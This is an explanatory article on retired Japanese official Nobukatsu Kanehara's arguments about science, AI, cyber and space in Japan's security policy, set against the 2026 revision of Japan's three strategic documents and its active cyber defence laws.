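# Nobukatsu Kanehara on artificial intelligence and emerging technologies in Japan's security strategy

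## Who Kanehara is and the policy debate Kanehara addresses

Nobukatsu Kanehara is a retired Japanese diplomat and national security official who writes and speaks on Japanese strategy. From 2012 to 2019 he was Assistant Chief Cabinet Secretary to Prime Minister Shinzo Abe. He is now Executive Director of the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a private foundation in Tokyo with programmes on security, the alliance with the United States and ocean policy. In an essay on Japan's security policy, he argues that science and technology determine military and national power, and that Japan should bring its research into defence. He discusses artificial intelligence (AI) alongside cyber, space and unmanned systems.

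Japan's government is rewriting its main security documents, and Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi has named AI as one of the reasons. Some of Kanehara's views resemble official policy and others go well beyond it, but they are his own, and he has held no government post since 2019.

### Career

Kanehara made his career in the Foreign Ministry. According to his official biography, the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Nobukatsu Kanehara*, he headed the ministry's Bureau of International Law, was deputy head of its Foreign Policy Bureau and held senior posts in Seoul and Washington. He was also Deputy Director of the Cabinet Intelligence and Research Office, which gathers and analyses intelligence for the prime minister. In 2013, while serving as Assistant Chief Cabinet Secretary, he became the first Deputy Secretary-General of the National Security Secretariat, the office in Japan's Cabinet Secretariat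 that supports the National Security Council and coordinates security policy. He held that post until he retired from government in 2019.

The biography lists work in international law, alliance management and intelligence, but none in science or engineering. Kanehara approaches technology as a strategist, interested in how it affects the balance of power. He was in office when Abe's cabinet adopted Japan's first National Security Strategy in December 2013, though the biography does not describe his part in it. He left government three years before the much larger rewrite of 2022.

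He was a professor at Doshisha University from 2020 to March 2025. The United States Studies Centre's *Professor Nobukatsu Kanehara* lists him in the law faculty's political science department. He now holds a chair at Reitaku University alongside his foundation post. He gave the keynote and the interview on nuclear weapons described below after retiring from government, so they do not bind any government and are not evidence of what he advised Abe.

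Kanehara's public views are recorded in the essay, talks, press interviews, and books and articles in Japanese. The essay is his main statement on technology, and the interview reports his words at some length. His talks are less well documented. For example, ICDS's *Nobukatsu Kanehara*, a speaker page from an Estonian security institute, has a biography but no remarks.

### The three strategic documents

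Japan sets out its security policy in three strategic documents. The National Security Strategy states the overall aims, the National Defense Strategy turns them into defence objectives and ways of meeting them, and the Defense Buildup Program sets force levels, equipment and spending. *Rethinking Japan's National Defense*, a May 2026 article on Nippon.com, dates the current versions to December 2022, when Fumio Kishida's cabinet rewrote all three, partly in response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They called for the ability to strike an enemy's missile bases, known as counterstrike capabilities, which earlier governments had thought incompatible with the constitution, and for raising defence spending from about 1 to 2 percent of gross domestic product.

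The government had planned the next revision for 2027, but Takaichi brought it forward to 2026. Her stated reasons were new forms of warfare and the need to prepare for protracted conflict, according to *Japan's security policy under Prime Minister Takaichi* (2026), a briefing paper from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs. China's spending is part of the background. *Rethinking Japan's National Defense* puts China's official 2026 defence budget at more than 40 trillion yen, up 15.4 trillion yen since 2022, while Japan's rose by 3.6 trillion. Japan had also met its old spending target of 2 percent in fiscal 2025, two years early, as Xinhua's *Japan's ruling LDP calls for defense spending hike* (2026) noted.

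Takaichi convened a panel of 15 experts under Kenichiro Sasae, a former ambassador to Washington, to advise on the revision. At its first meeting, on 27 April 2026, she said that advances such as AI and quantum technology "are becoming decisive factors in security", according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Expert Panel to Consider National Security* (2026). Her statement is close to Kanehara's own thesis, but that does not show that he influenced it. He is not among the attendees in the minutes of the first meeting, the Cabinet Secretariat's *総合的な国力から安全保障を考える有識者会議（第１回）議事要旨* (2026), or of the June meeting, the Cabinet Secretariat's *総合的な国力から安全保障を考える有識者会議（第２回）議事要旨* (2026), so the panel's conclusions are not his.

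### Comprehensive national power and dual-use technology

The government has organised the revision around "comprehensive national power", a phrase that appears in the panel's full title. It means diplomatic, defence, economic, technological, information and human resources taken together. The 2022 strategy already included all of these except human resources.

Japan's "comprehensive security" of the 1980s also promised to look at national safety as a whole, but one panel member recalled that its main point at the time was that Japan should not put too much into defence. In the 2026 version, defence is the core, and the other resources exist partly to sustain it. Kazuto Suzuki, another member, explained why in a memo attached to the April minutes. A country drawn into a war has to go on fighting it, so it must keep civilian life running, repair its infrastructure and maintain supplies of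 weapons and ammunition over a long period, which makes factories and reliable foreign suppliers part of defence.

Technology connects several of the six resources, because much of what armed forces now want comes from civilian industry. Dual-use technologies, such as AI, drones and satellites, have both civilian and military uses. In the panel's clearest example, a member pointed out in June that drones in Ukraine use commercially available airframes and software built on open-source code. Soldiers find a need at the front, and developers adapt what is already on the market to meet it.

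Panel members thought Japan was badly placed to work this way because it fixes procurement specifications in advance and buys over long periods. One member wanted a "reverse dual-use" approach that converts advanced civilian technology for defence. Another said private companies would commit themselves to defence work only if it also had civilian uses. A member also raised a danger of this overlap, citing reports that parts possibly traceable to Japanese companies keep turning up in Russian weapons in Ukraine. Most are probably general-purpose goods that nobody in Japan sold for military use, and the member worried about how to reduce such cases without deterring companies from legitimate trade.

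### Where the revision stands

By early December 2026 the government had not yet adopted the new documents. It aims to finish on 18 December, after the panel delivers its report in the week of 7 December, according to Japanese reports relayed by Chinese state television (CCTV News, *日本拟年内修订“安保三文件*, 2026). Chinese state outlets are hostile to the revision, so their commentary needs more caution than the dates and figures they take from the Japanese press.

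The outline of the new National Security Strategy became public in November. It proposes strengthening all six kinds of national power and promoting a "virtuous cycle" between defence and the economy, according to National Business Daily's *日本推动年内修订“安保三文件” 《国家安全保障战略》框架方案曝光* (2026). It also brings into security policy the use of space, energy and public infrastructure, as well as "cognitive warfare", the contest to shape what people at home and abroad believe. The Star's *As Japan looks to strengthen its defences and security strategy* (2026) also reports the concept of "collective resilience", meant to reduce reliance on China for minerals, energy and food.

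The military side of the strategy centres on denial, which means convincing an adversary that an invasion would bring it heavy losses. Jiji Press's *(Update) Japan to Feature Denial Capabilities in Security Documents* (2026) reported that the government would pair this with more peacetime production of equipment and expected the documents to address "new ways of warfare" involving AI and drones. The Defense Ministry had already requested 8.9 trillion yen for the next fiscal year, with drones and AI prominent in its plans. Yamaguchi (2026), in *Japan to beef up its defense with drones, AI and missiles*, described that total as preliminary and likely to grow once the cabinet approves the new strategy.

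How much defence spending will grow is still in dispute. The current plan provides about 43 trillion yen for fiscal 2023 to 2027. In mid-November, Xinhua's *Japan plans to raise defense spending to 60 tln yen* (2026) cited a report by the Japanese news agency Kyodo of 60 trillion yen for fiscal 2027 to 2031. Two weeks later the Asahi Shimbun reported a lower figure, 56.3 trillion yen, which Li (2026) cited in *Japan pushes for substantial increase in defense spending*. Some members of the two governing parties want 70 trillion to over 80 trillion yen, according to News On Japan's *Japan Eyes Massive Expansion of Five-Year Defense Spending*. Critics ask how the increase will affect household burdens and public services. The Mainichi Shimbun warned in an editorial against building up defence beyond the country's means and called for diplomacy to ease regional tensions as part of the strategy.

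### Kanehara's outlook: a weaker Japan and a less dominant ally

Kanehara gave his general view of Japan's position in a keynote for the Asia Pacific Conference at Ritsumeikan Asia Pacific University. According to the published summary, Kanehara's *Japan's Path in a Turbulent Global Landscape*, Japan faces the war in Ukraine and tension in the Taiwan Strait while its national power declines. The United States has also lost influence, and Japan, as the largest allied nation in Asia, "bears significant responsibility". The summary calls for a "pragmatic, realistic national strategy" and identifies domestic political divisions "reminiscent of the Cold War" as one obstacle.

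Those divisions go back to the founding of the postwar state. The 1946 constitution renounced war and prohibited "war potential". During the Cold War, Japan came under pressure to rearm and to sign a security treaty with the United States, but the prohibition stayed in place. Defence policy has had to accommodate both. Proposals to raise defence spending or loosen restrictions on the military still tend to revive the dispute, and Kanehara takes a side in it when he calls for realism.

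The summary is an undated abstract of an upcoming talk and offers little evidence. It does not quantify Japan's decline, describe the contents of the realistic strategy, or mention AI. It does help explain why someone with Kanehara's concerns would turn to science policy, though it does not make that connection itself. A country that is in decline and can rely less on its ally has reason to look for strengths it has but does not use, and civilian research is an obvious candidate.

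Others in Japan hold similar views of the United States in 2026. Suzuki told the expert panel that the new strategy should assume the alliance will enter a new phase, and that Japan should do all it can for itself before expecting help. *Rethinking Japan's National Defense* raised the more immediate concern that the war with Iran, which the United States and Israel began in February 2026, would draw American resources and attention away from East Asia.

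### The proposal on nuclear-armed ships

Kanehara's most specific recent proposal concerns Japan's ban on the entry of nuclear weapons into the country. The ban is one of three nonnuclear principles Japan has followed since 1967; the other two are that it will not possess or produce nuclear weapons. In Jiji Press' *Nuke-Armed Ship’s Call on Japan to Help Deter China* (2026), an interview published on 26 August, Kanehara said Japan should abolish the ban or rewrite it as a commitment to "not let an adversary attack" Japan with a nuclear weapon. Nuclear-armed American ships could then call at Japanese ports.

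Kanehara argues that to deter China, whose nuclear forces are growing, Japan must be able to say that the United States will hit back. Washington has pledged its strategic nuclear weapons to Japan's defence, but he considers them too destructive for practical use, which makes the threat hard to believe. He therefore wants Tokyo to discuss with Washington whether the United States would use lower-yield tactical nuclear weapons if China keeps developing such weapons and threatens to use them.

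The United States neither confirms nor denies where its nuclear weapons are, while Tokyo maintains that visiting American warships carry none. Kanehara said Tokyo's position "can be called a 'lie'". The position causes no practical trouble today because the United States stopped deploying tactical nuclear weapons at sea after the Cold War. But he expects nuclear-armed cruise missiles to return to American vessels, probably in the second half of the 2030s, and Japan would then have to accept ships without knowing what they carry. The government still relies on a 2010 statement by Katsuya Okada, then foreign minister, that the administration of the day would decide in an emergency. Kanehara finds this inadequate because it leaves open who would decide.

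He said the issue divides the nation and Takaichi will fail if she seems to force the change through. He said an expert panel should debate it openly, and she should go ahead only with majority support.

The panel discussed it in June, and the minutes show that members disagreed. One wanted to review the ban on entry. Another preferred to keep the principles and interpret them flexibly, including on whether a port call counts as entry. A third liked the idea of not letting anyone fire nuclear weapons into Japan, which is close to Kanehara's wording, but wanted the panel to leave the three principles alone. Atsuko Higashino, a panel member and professor at the University of Tsukuba, told reporters that many colleagues opposed taking up the issue in this revision, according to Jiji Press' *Experts Cautious about Revising Japan’s Nonnuclear Principles* (2026).

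In November, *「緊急時」核持ち込み容認/安保３文書改定 例外明記案を検討* (2026), in the Communist Party's newspaper Shimbun Akahata, reported that the government was considering a written exception for emergencies. Even that would be narrower than what Kanehara wants, since his argument also covers routine visits. China News Service's *日本推动修订“安保三文件”引批评* (2026) reported that several participants at a meeting of the ruling party's security commission on 1 December were cautious about it. The reports of 4 December said the panel was leaning towards keeping the principles, though some want to discuss the ban on entry. Kanehara's test was majority support, which these reports suggest the panel has not given.

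Higashino also disagrees with Kanehara about the purpose of the revision. In Adnkronos' *Deterrence Can Be Enhanced without Nonnuclear Rule Change* (2026), a Jiji Press interview published the same day as his, she said the revision is mainly meant to respond to emerging forms of warfare, including operations with drones and AI. She also complained that the debate does not distinguish a temporary port call from the full introduction of nuclear weapons, or an emergency from peacetime. Kanehara's interview does not mention AI, drones or research policy. An interview about nuclear weapons is poor evidence of how he ranks other subjects, but he had raised the theme before. The Stimson Center's *Japan’s Strategic Future and Implications for the US-Japan Alliance* cites an earlier Japanese article in which he argued that Japan needs "nuclear sharing", an arrangement that gives an ally a part in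 planning for or delivering American nuclear weapons. For Kanehara, then, better technology does not remove the need for an American nuclear threat that China would believe.

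## Kanehara's case for bringing Japanese research into defence

In *Japan's National Security Policies and Science and Technology*, Kanehara argues that Japan has weakened itself, commercially as well as militarily, by cutting its scientists off from its defence. The site that hosts the essay lists it under March 2022. He probably finished it before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, since he mentions a report that reached the government on 1 February and discusses Russia's 2014 seizure of Crimea but not the invasion. The essay is older than the current strategic documents and most of the policies that now resemble it.

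### From the industrial revolution to the "valley of death"

Kanehara opens with his thesis, "Science and technology decide the winner of any war." In his account, the industrial revolution gave European states the power to divide up the world. Submarines, tanks, radar and aircraft made the world wars far deadlier, nuclear weapons helped bring on the Cold War, and satellites and computers followed. Japan kept up with Western military technology until its defeat in 1945, which left it behind in nuclear weapons, military satellites and later cyber weapons. Because research elsewhere never stops, Kanehara expects a country that stands still to lose on the battlefield.

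Kanehara also makes an economic argument about what he and others call the "valley of death", the stage between research and the market at which an invention works but no company will pay to turn it into a product, because any profit is too distant or uncertain. Such inventions are shelved or go to foreign buyers. Since some of them could transform warfare, Kanehara thinks the state should make large, risky investments at this stage and look 30 or 50 years ahead. He says the United States does this through the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's fund for high-risk research, and China through "military-civil fusion", its policy of joining civilian and military development. Japan has no equivalent, and he blames this for the decline of its defence industry and of its industrial technology in general.

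Kanehara's argument is weakest in its last step, the claim that universities' distance from the military caused the decline. His only evidence for this is the comparison with the United States and China. Japanese electronics and car makers were among the best in the world in the 1980s, when universities were at least as distant from the military as they are now.

### Does technology decide wars?

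The historical record is more mixed than his opening sentence suggests. Germany flew jet fighters and fired ballistic missiles in the Second World War, but lost to countries that produced far more military equipment overall. The United States had much better technology than its enemies in Vietnam and Afghanistan but failed in both wars. The Taliban had taken Kabul only seven months before the essay appeared.

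Kanehara's best examples are the two American wars against Iraq. In 1991 satellites gave American forces positions, images and synchronised timing. In 2003 fast computing helped them find enemy units and assign weapons to them. Iraq's army collapsed both times. But the United States was also far larger and richer than Iraq, and in 1991 it led a broad coalition. Kanehara also credits the supply units that kept ammunition moving forward with the troops, and their work depended on organisation as much as invention. The technology that won the 2003 invasion did not prevent the years of insurgency that followed.

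Bryan Clark, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute in Washington, has a theory that contradicts Kanehara's view of the past but supports his view of the future. At a symposium in December 2021, summarised in the National Institute for Defense Studies' *議長総括*, Clark said that the capacity to manufacture weapons decided who won in the industrial era. He expected civilian innovation to end that era.

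Recent wars suggest that it has not ended yet. In the June minutes of the government's expert panel, one member listed what the fighting in Ukraine, in the Red Sea and between Israel and Iran had in common. Forces use up weapons much faster than peacetime factories make them, cheap drones use up expensive interceptors, and an army's strength depends on the industry behind it. The member also listed rapid delivery of AI and other software. Another member passed on claims that Russia now copies Ukrainian battlefield technology within weeks, with help from Chinese AI. That member advised treating uncopyable technology as unrealistic and building a permanent cycle of testing, mass production and updating. If that is right, no single invention is likely to decide a long war, and the ability to keep producing new ones matters more.

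The evidence supports a more modest claim than Kanehara's. A country that falls far enough behind in technology can lose a war because of it, but a country that is ahead still needs factories, large enough forces, organisation and usually allies. That is reason enough to pay for military research, but a finance ministry could not use it to decide whether the next billion yen should go to a laboratory or an ammunition plant. Kanehara does not discuss that choice.

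### Why Japanese academics kept away

Kanehara traces the separation to what he calls the "yoke of defeat" and to the legacy of the Cold War. The Allied occupation feared a revival of the imperial forces and set out to remove Japan's technological and industrial capacity for war. Academics and companies had to renounce military work to continue their research. The Cold War then divided Japanese politics. The Liberal Democratic Party supported the American alliance, the Socialists wanted unarmed neutrality, and academia stayed sympathetic to the left. Kanehara writes that the Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, and other academic circles indirectly served Soviet interests. He offers no evidence for this beyond their opposition to rearmament and the alliance.

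In 1950, a year after its founding, the Science Council of Japan vowed never to take part in scientific research for war, and in 1967 it made a similar vow about research for military purposes. Its *Statement on Research for Military Security* (2017) attributes both vows to regret for scientists' part in the war effort and fear that the same thing could happen again. Kanehara leaves out this explanation. Pressure from the occupation may help to explain the 1950 vow, but the occupation had ended 15 years before the 1967 vow.

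The dispute resumed in fiscal 2015, when the Defense Ministry's procurement agency began offering research grants to universities, institutes and companies. The Japan Times (2017) traced the programme to Abe's 2013 National Security Strategy and reported that its budget grew from 300 million yen in the first year to 600 million in 2016 and 11 billion in 2017. In March 2017 the Council reaffirmed its two earlier vows.

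Kanehara writes that the Council "instructed the national universities to refuse cooperation", but the Council's statement was milder. It criticised the programme and asked each university to review, on technical and ethical grounds, any proposal that might serve military research. Reaffirming the vows pushed universities towards refusal, but the decision remained theirs, and some chose not to refuse. Nishiyama (2021), in *Academic Research for Defense*, cites an Asahi Shimbun report that Utsunomiya University turned down researchers' demand that it stop military research. In his essay three months later, Kanehara described the academic community as having "consistently refused" to work with the Defense Ministry. He also claims, without giving a source, that national universities hire only people who have promised in writing to avoid military research.

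The wider public seems much less reluctant. In a Cabinet Office survey in late 2022, 83.6 percent of respondents favoured using advanced technology from universities and companies for defence, and 15.1 percent were against, according to *科学技術の防衛活用賛成 8割 内閣府世論調査で判明* (2023). Of the 3,000 people surveyed, 1,602 replied. The government had never asked the question before, so the result cannot show whether opinion has changed. The question also did not cover the conditions under which researchers would work, which were the Council's concern.

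### The objection from academic freedom

In 2017, the Council was mainly concerned with who controls research. It argued that science develops soundly only if researchers direct their own work and publish without restriction, and that political powers have often restricted or mobilised science. The Defense Ministry's programme sought projects likely to contribute to future equipment, and the agency's officials, not outside experts, managed their progress. The Council feared that the state would gain influence over the direction of research and what scientists could disclose, even after a project had ended. It wanted the government to spend more on civilian research instead.

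One could object that the Council itself restricted freedom by discouraging scientists from work they might want to do. Satoru Ikeuchi, an emeritus professor who supports the 2017 statement, answers this objection in *軍事研究と学問の自由について*. He argues that academic freedom exists only where research is autonomous and open and those in power do not intervene, and that scientists have a duty to maintain these conditions. On this view, academic freedom does not entitle each researcher to do anything at all, and a researcher who freely accepts a military grant can still weaken it for everyone.

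Nishiyama, of the Institute for Future Engineering, points to the programme's rules, which let grant holders publish freely, impose no secrecy and bar the ministry from interfering. If officials follow them, the rules address much of the objection in the case of basic research. But Kanehara wants the research to lead to weapons, and secrecy is normal in weapons development.

Kanehara replies that the Council belonged to the Cabinet Office, and that officials who cannot accept an elected prime minister's policy should resign. This argument has some force against a state body that opposes government policy, but it does not address publication, secrecy or control over the direction of research. Kanehara also lists confidential patents among the issues for economic security policy, without saying how they would fit with open science.

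He also does not discuss the best-known test of his principle, the government's refusal in September 2020 to appoint some of the Council's nominees. As Sogabe recounts in *学術会議問題からあらためて「学問の自由」を考える*, several constitutional scholars called this an attack on academic freedom, while the government answered that the rejected nominees were still free as individuals to research, publish and teach. The government later drew up plans to turn the Council into a corporation outside the state. Hyodo, in *学術体制の「国策化」をねらう日本学術会議「法改正」問題*, attacked the plans as an attempt to make scholarship serve national policy. The plans would also undercut Kanehara's argument, because scientists in an outside corporation would not be civil servants who owe the prime minister obedience.

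### The research budgets

Kanehara objects mostly to who receives Japan's research money. He puts the annual science and technology budget at 4 trillion yen, about 4 percent of all government spending, and thinks scientists get it "without due consideration". The Council for Science, Technology and Innovation, which the prime minister chairs, allocates the budget under five-year plans. According to Kanehara, the Science Council had a permanent seat on it while the Defense Ministry had none. About half the money, by his estimate, goes to universities and institutes under the education ministry, while the Defense Ministry gets 200 billion yen. The education ministry's share includes 800 billion yen for university administration, which he says has nothing to do with research.

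The table shows the defence share calculated from his figures. One row replaces his rounded total with the official fiscal 2022 total of 4.2198 trillion yen, from the Cabinet Office's *科学技術関係予算 令和５年度概算要求について* (2022).

| | Total, trillion yen | Defence part, trillion yen | Defence share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, Kanehara's figures | 4.0 | 0.2 | 5% |
| Japan, official total | 4.22 | 0.2 (Kanehara) | 4.7% |
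| United States, Pentagon only | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| United States, Pentagon and Department of Energy | 20 | 12 | 60% |

Kanehara quotes the 60 percent figure, which includes the Department of Energy. The department develops nuclear weapons but also funds much civilian science, so 50 percent is a fairer comparison with Japan's 5 percent. The Japanese total also includes spending on bringing technologies into use, not only research. Excluding the 800 billion yen for university administration would raise Japan's share to 6.25 percent, but none of these corrections narrows the gap much.

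The official totals have since risen to 5.0525 trillion yen in fiscal 2025 and a provisional request of 5.5554 trillion for fiscal 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *科学技術関係予算 令和８年度概算要求について* (2025). These totals do not show the defence share, but the Defense Ministry would have needed about 253 billion yen in fiscal 2025 to keep its 5 percent, and about 2.5 trillion to match the American share.

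Kanehara also compared the science budget, which he put at 4 trillion yen, with the defence budget, which he put at 5 trillion. On those figures, science spending was 80 percent of defence spending. In fiscal 2025 it was 58 percent, as defence spending had risen to 8.7005 trillion yen, according to the government summary *令和８年度 防衛関係予算のポイント*. The defence figure for fiscal 2026 is 9.0353 trillion. Since Kanehara wrote, Japan has become much more willing to spend on defence, and its science budget has grown far more slowly.

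### What Kanehara recommends

His model is DARPA. As he describes it, the agency picks an engineer's idea after strict screening and pays for a prototype, and the engineer must then start a company. Once the product has succeeded on the market and matured, research organisations such as RAND and MITRE study its military uses, and defence companies put the promising applications into production. His example of success is Moderna, the vaccine maker. His account is simplified, since DARPA also funds universities and large defence companies and does not generally require anyone to found a start-up. He wants companies to commercialise risky technology after the state has paid for the riskiest stage.

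Japan had already tried programmes on the DARPA model. Kanehara dismisses two of them, ImPACT and Moonshot, because they produced no new technology for national security. But he judged Moonshot early, given that its goals run to 2050 and he himself asks the government to think decades ahead.

His one concrete institutional proposal is an international centre for quantum and cyber research in Yokosuka, a port city near Tokyo where the Self-Defense Forces and the telecommunications company NTT both have a presence. It would be independent of the two agencies that he says channel most civilian research money. He compares it to Beersheba, Israel's cyber research hub, and imagines a second Tsukuba, the science city north of Tokyo, without the postwar inhibitions. He gives no budget, staffing plan or publication rules. He objects to existing universities' hiring practices and to their exclusion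 of Self-Defense Forces personnel from graduate schools, but he makes no detailed proposal for changing them, and the new centre would bypass them.

### What Japan has done since

Kanehara has a documented link to one later policy, the economic security bills of 2022. He sat on the government panel whose February 2022 report preceded them. According to The Tokyo Foundation, the bills covered supply chains, critical infrastructure, joint public and private development of key technologies, and the nondisclosure of sensitive patents. His membership of the panel does not show which ideas were his. There is no evidence that he influenced the policies below.

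The Defense Ministry opened a defence innovation institute in October 2024. Japan Press Weekly, a left-wing paper critical of the plan, described it as part of an attempt to build a joint research system for the military, industry and academia modelled on DARPA, which is also Kanehara's chosen model. In March 2026 the government brought national security into its five-year science plan, according to Academic Jobs, a higher education jobs site. Earlier plans had deliberately kept science policy and defence apart.

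The decision closest to the Yokosuka centre came in July 2026, when the innovation council whose membership Kanehara had criticised adopted a strategy to build foundations for defence-related research at universities and national institutes, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt to Work with Industries, Academia on Dual-Use Tech*. By fiscal 2030 the government will set up research bases outside universities, with protection against leaks, where scientists from different institutions can work together. Like Kanehara, the government chose separate sites, but it also wants universities to take part. They may be more willing than he assumed. Academic Jobs reported that universities and research institutes sent a record 123 applications to the Defense Ministry's grant programme in fiscal 2025, up from 44 the year before.

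The 2026 defence white paper, which the cabinet approved on 4 August, has a new section on defence production that treats commercial technology as essential to Japan's military edge. Robson and Kusumoto (2026) quote its claim that it is now "extremely difficult in practice" to tell civilian from security technologies. This claim supports Kanehara's argument against the Science Council, since universities can hardly avoid military research if nobody can tell where it begins. But it also weakens his budget comparison, because some of the 95 percent he counted as lost to defence must have been useful for defence.

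The ministry also wants to work with start-ups. Members of the expert panel noted that the American government pays for start-ups' research, becomes their first customer and promises to buy a certain quantity. One member said banks will lend once they can see government orders ahead. Kanehara's essay covers funding for prototypes but not such purchase commitments.

Developing AI domestically has become a separate goal. In October 2025 officials were drafting a plan for Japan to "not rely excessively on foreign players" for AI that would determine national power, according to Kyodo News' *Japan to promote domestic AI development for national security* (2025). The plan included better pay for researchers, advanced chips and a successor to the Fugaku supercomputer. Japan was well behind in both developing and using AI. In fiscal 2024 the share of people with experience of generative AI was about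 27 percent in Japan, nearly 69 percent in the United States and 81 percent in China. In August 2026 government experts warned that a foreign supplier could suspend its service or extract data, according to the OECD's *Japan Assesses Risks of Relying on Foreign AI for National Security*, an automatically generated summary.

At the panel's June meeting, one member proposed using defence orders to build Japan's AI industry. The member thought uncertain demand was a major obstacle for Japanese AI companies, and that the armed forces could provide the demand they needed. Orders for military applications would support a Japanese AI model for defence, the computing power to run it, and chips designed and made in Japan, and civilian AI would also benefit. This is close to Kanehara's reasoning that defence money can support a technology when the market will not yet do so. But the member also said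 the Defense Ministry still bought very little from start-ups.

Kanehara does not mention artificial intelligence by name in his essay. He chose quantum and cyber research as the fields for Yokosuka. He worried about Japan's failure to cooperate with the United States on technology, not about depending on American suppliers.

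## Cyber, space, unmanned systems and AI as military power, and their risks

Kanehara made his most specific demands about cyber defence, and Japan has since met several of them in law. He wrote more briefly about satellites and drones. His essay does not name AI, and a summary of talks he gave in Singapore in 2025 mentions it once, so most of the evidence for how he weighs the risks of new weapons comes from his remarks on drones.

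### Why Kanehara wants Japan to hit back in cyberspace

Kanehara argues that a well-trained young soldier can now cut a country's lifelines with a cyberattack, whereas bombing an enemy's cities once took an air force that poor countries could not afford. Power plants and substations head his long list of targets, which also includes water, airports, banks and dams. He warns that Japan and its forces could be "already dead before they fight" after a massive attack.

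He concludes that deterrence does not work in cyberspace, because it depends on transparency and some minimum of trust, and a victim of hacking cannot know beforehand who will attack. In his view, the only defence left is to identify the attacker as fast as possible and strike back to stop further attacks. But if Japan can identify an attacker quickly enough to strike back, it can also threaten that attacker in advance, which is how deterrence works. His argument works better for stopping an attack in progress than for punishing one, because stopping it requires finding the right machine rather than the government behind it.

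Kanehara also says the decisive work happens in peacetime, when intelligence agencies study an opponent's systems and plant malicious software. The war in Ukraine supports his point about timing. Osawa (2024) recounts in *新国家安保戦略とサイバー、情報戦への対応* that Russia had run an information campaign against Ukraine's pro-European politics since 2014, and that three waves of cyberattacks began in mid-January 2022, weeks before the invasion. But Ukraine's government and army kept working, which suggests that a prepared country can withstand more than Kanehara feared.

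In early 2022 he thought Japan was unprepared. The Self-Defense Forces were about to launch a cyber unit, but they had no legal right to active defence and were authorised to protect only their own facilities, not the rest of the government or civilian infrastructure. They also lacked the means to trace attackers or hit back. He wrote that the government's cybersecurity centre responded to incidents when it should have been a command post.

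### The active cyber defence laws

In the National Security Strategy of December 2022, Japan's government promised to introduce active cyber defence, which means detecting serious cyberattacks early and acting against their source before or while they do harm. The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed two laws for this purpose in May 2025. *能動的サイバー防御の実装に向けた残された論点（後編）* (Sasaki, 2025) lists three parts of the policy: cooperation with companies (including information sharing), analysis of communications data, and access and neutralisation.

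Suppose hackers working for a foreign state break into a Japanese power company and plant software that could shut down its substations. Because the company operates critical infrastructure, it must register its important computers with the government and report any intrusion it finds. The government can then tell other utilities what to look for, through a council whose members have a duty of confidentiality, and a second company may find the same software before anyone uses it.

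The company's report may show that the software contacts a server abroad, but the company cannot see what else that server is doing. To find out, the government uses communications data, which it can obtain by agreement with the company. With approval from an independent commission, it can also copy, without users' consent, certain traffic that enters, leaves or crosses Japan. An automatic filter keeps technical information, such as internet addresses and commands to machines, and discards the text of messages. Analysts might discover that the server is also sending commands to computers at a gas supplier.

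Police can then enter the server and disable it, for instance by deleting the attackers' program. They normally need the commission's approval first, and they must consult the foreign minister if the server is abroad. If the attack comes from overseas and is especially sophisticated and organised, the prime minister can order the Self-Defense Forces to act too. NIDS, the Defense Ministry's research institute, describes this as a joint task with the police. The hackers may still have other servers, and the power company still has to clean its own network.

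The laws give the Self-Defense Forces a role beyond their own bases, as Kanehara wanted, and a new National Cybersecurity Office has replaced the centre he criticised. But the laws let officials disable a server only to prevent serious harm, not simply to retaliate.

### Secrecy of communications and foreign sovereignty

Article 21 of Japan's constitution protects the secrecy of communications. Opponents of the laws argue that this protection covers more than the text of a message, since addresses and times can show who is in contact with whom. The government replies that the filter, the commission and the exclusion of traffic between two points inside Japan limit the intrusion to what public safety requires. The Diet also added a clause against unduly restricting the secrecy of communications.

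Because of these limits, the government may not use this power to collect domestic traffic, even when hackers take over a computer in Osaka and attack the power company from there. The limits also leave the public dependent on the commission, because offensive cyber operations are usually secret. Sasaki notes complaints that the analysis of communications data is opaque, and worries that officials who keep too much secret may be unable to judge whether their operations worked. Sasaki recommends planning what to tell the public and involving companies in the assessment.

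The objection that active cyber defence may violate foreign sovereignty is harder to answer. The server used against the power company may be in a third country and belong to a business that doesn't know hackers are using it. Harada points out in *能動的サイバー防御の地平* that international law on such measures in another state's territory remains unsettled. Harada sees active cyber defence as a realistic but incomplete response to a growing threat, and wants Japan to decide how much risk it will accept.

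Japan's main legal answer is the doctrine of necessity, under which a state may breach an obligation if nothing else will protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. That might cover action against hackers who are about to black out a region, but it might not cover removing software that has sat unused in a substation for a year, even though that is when removal would be safest. Japan could instead call its action a countermeasure, but it would then have to show that a state was responsible for the attack, which again raises the problem of identification. Kanehara, who once headed the Foreign Ministry's international law bureau, is well qualified to address this but does not do so in the essay.

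Kanehara had a 15-minute speaking slot at a cybersecurity symposium in Tokyo on 29 October 2025 and then chaired a panel on the new laws, according to Keio University's programme (2025). The four panellists were a retired American admiral, a British Embassy official, a technology chief from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, and a consultant. The programme does not include his remarks.

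The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, where Kanehara is Executive Director, co-hosted the next symposium in October 2026, and its theme included AI and quantum technology. In the announcement of Keio University's *16th International Cybersecurity Symposium* (2026), the organisers, not Kanehara, warned of continuous attacks "driven by highly advanced AI" and gave the same month as the target for putting the cyber defence laws into effect.

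AI would make part of Kanehara's argument more urgent. News On Japan's *AI Transforms Cyber Conflict as Deterrence Becomes More Difficult* reports that Keio professor Tsuchiya, who served on the government's panel on active cyber defence, said AI had fundamentally changed cyberattacks. The article describes attacks that are faster, automated and continuous. If so, defenders have less time to find a server, obtain the commission's approval and consult the foreign minister. The government will be tempted to automate more of the response, and it could then act on a mistaken identification before anyone notices the error.

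### Satellites and quantum technology

Kanehara sees satellites as a military strength that has become a weakness, because armed forces depend on them for images, positioning, timing and communication. An enemy can destroy or hack satellites, jam their signals or attack their ground stations. He writes that the United States and the Soviet Union tacitly agreed not to make space a battlefield, and that China broke with this by testing an anti-satellite weapon. This credits the superpowers with too much restraint, since both tested such weapons during the Cold War, and in 1985 an American fighter destroyed a satellite with a missile. Still, China's 2007 test showed that a third country could threaten the satellites on which American forces, and therefore Japan's defence, relied.

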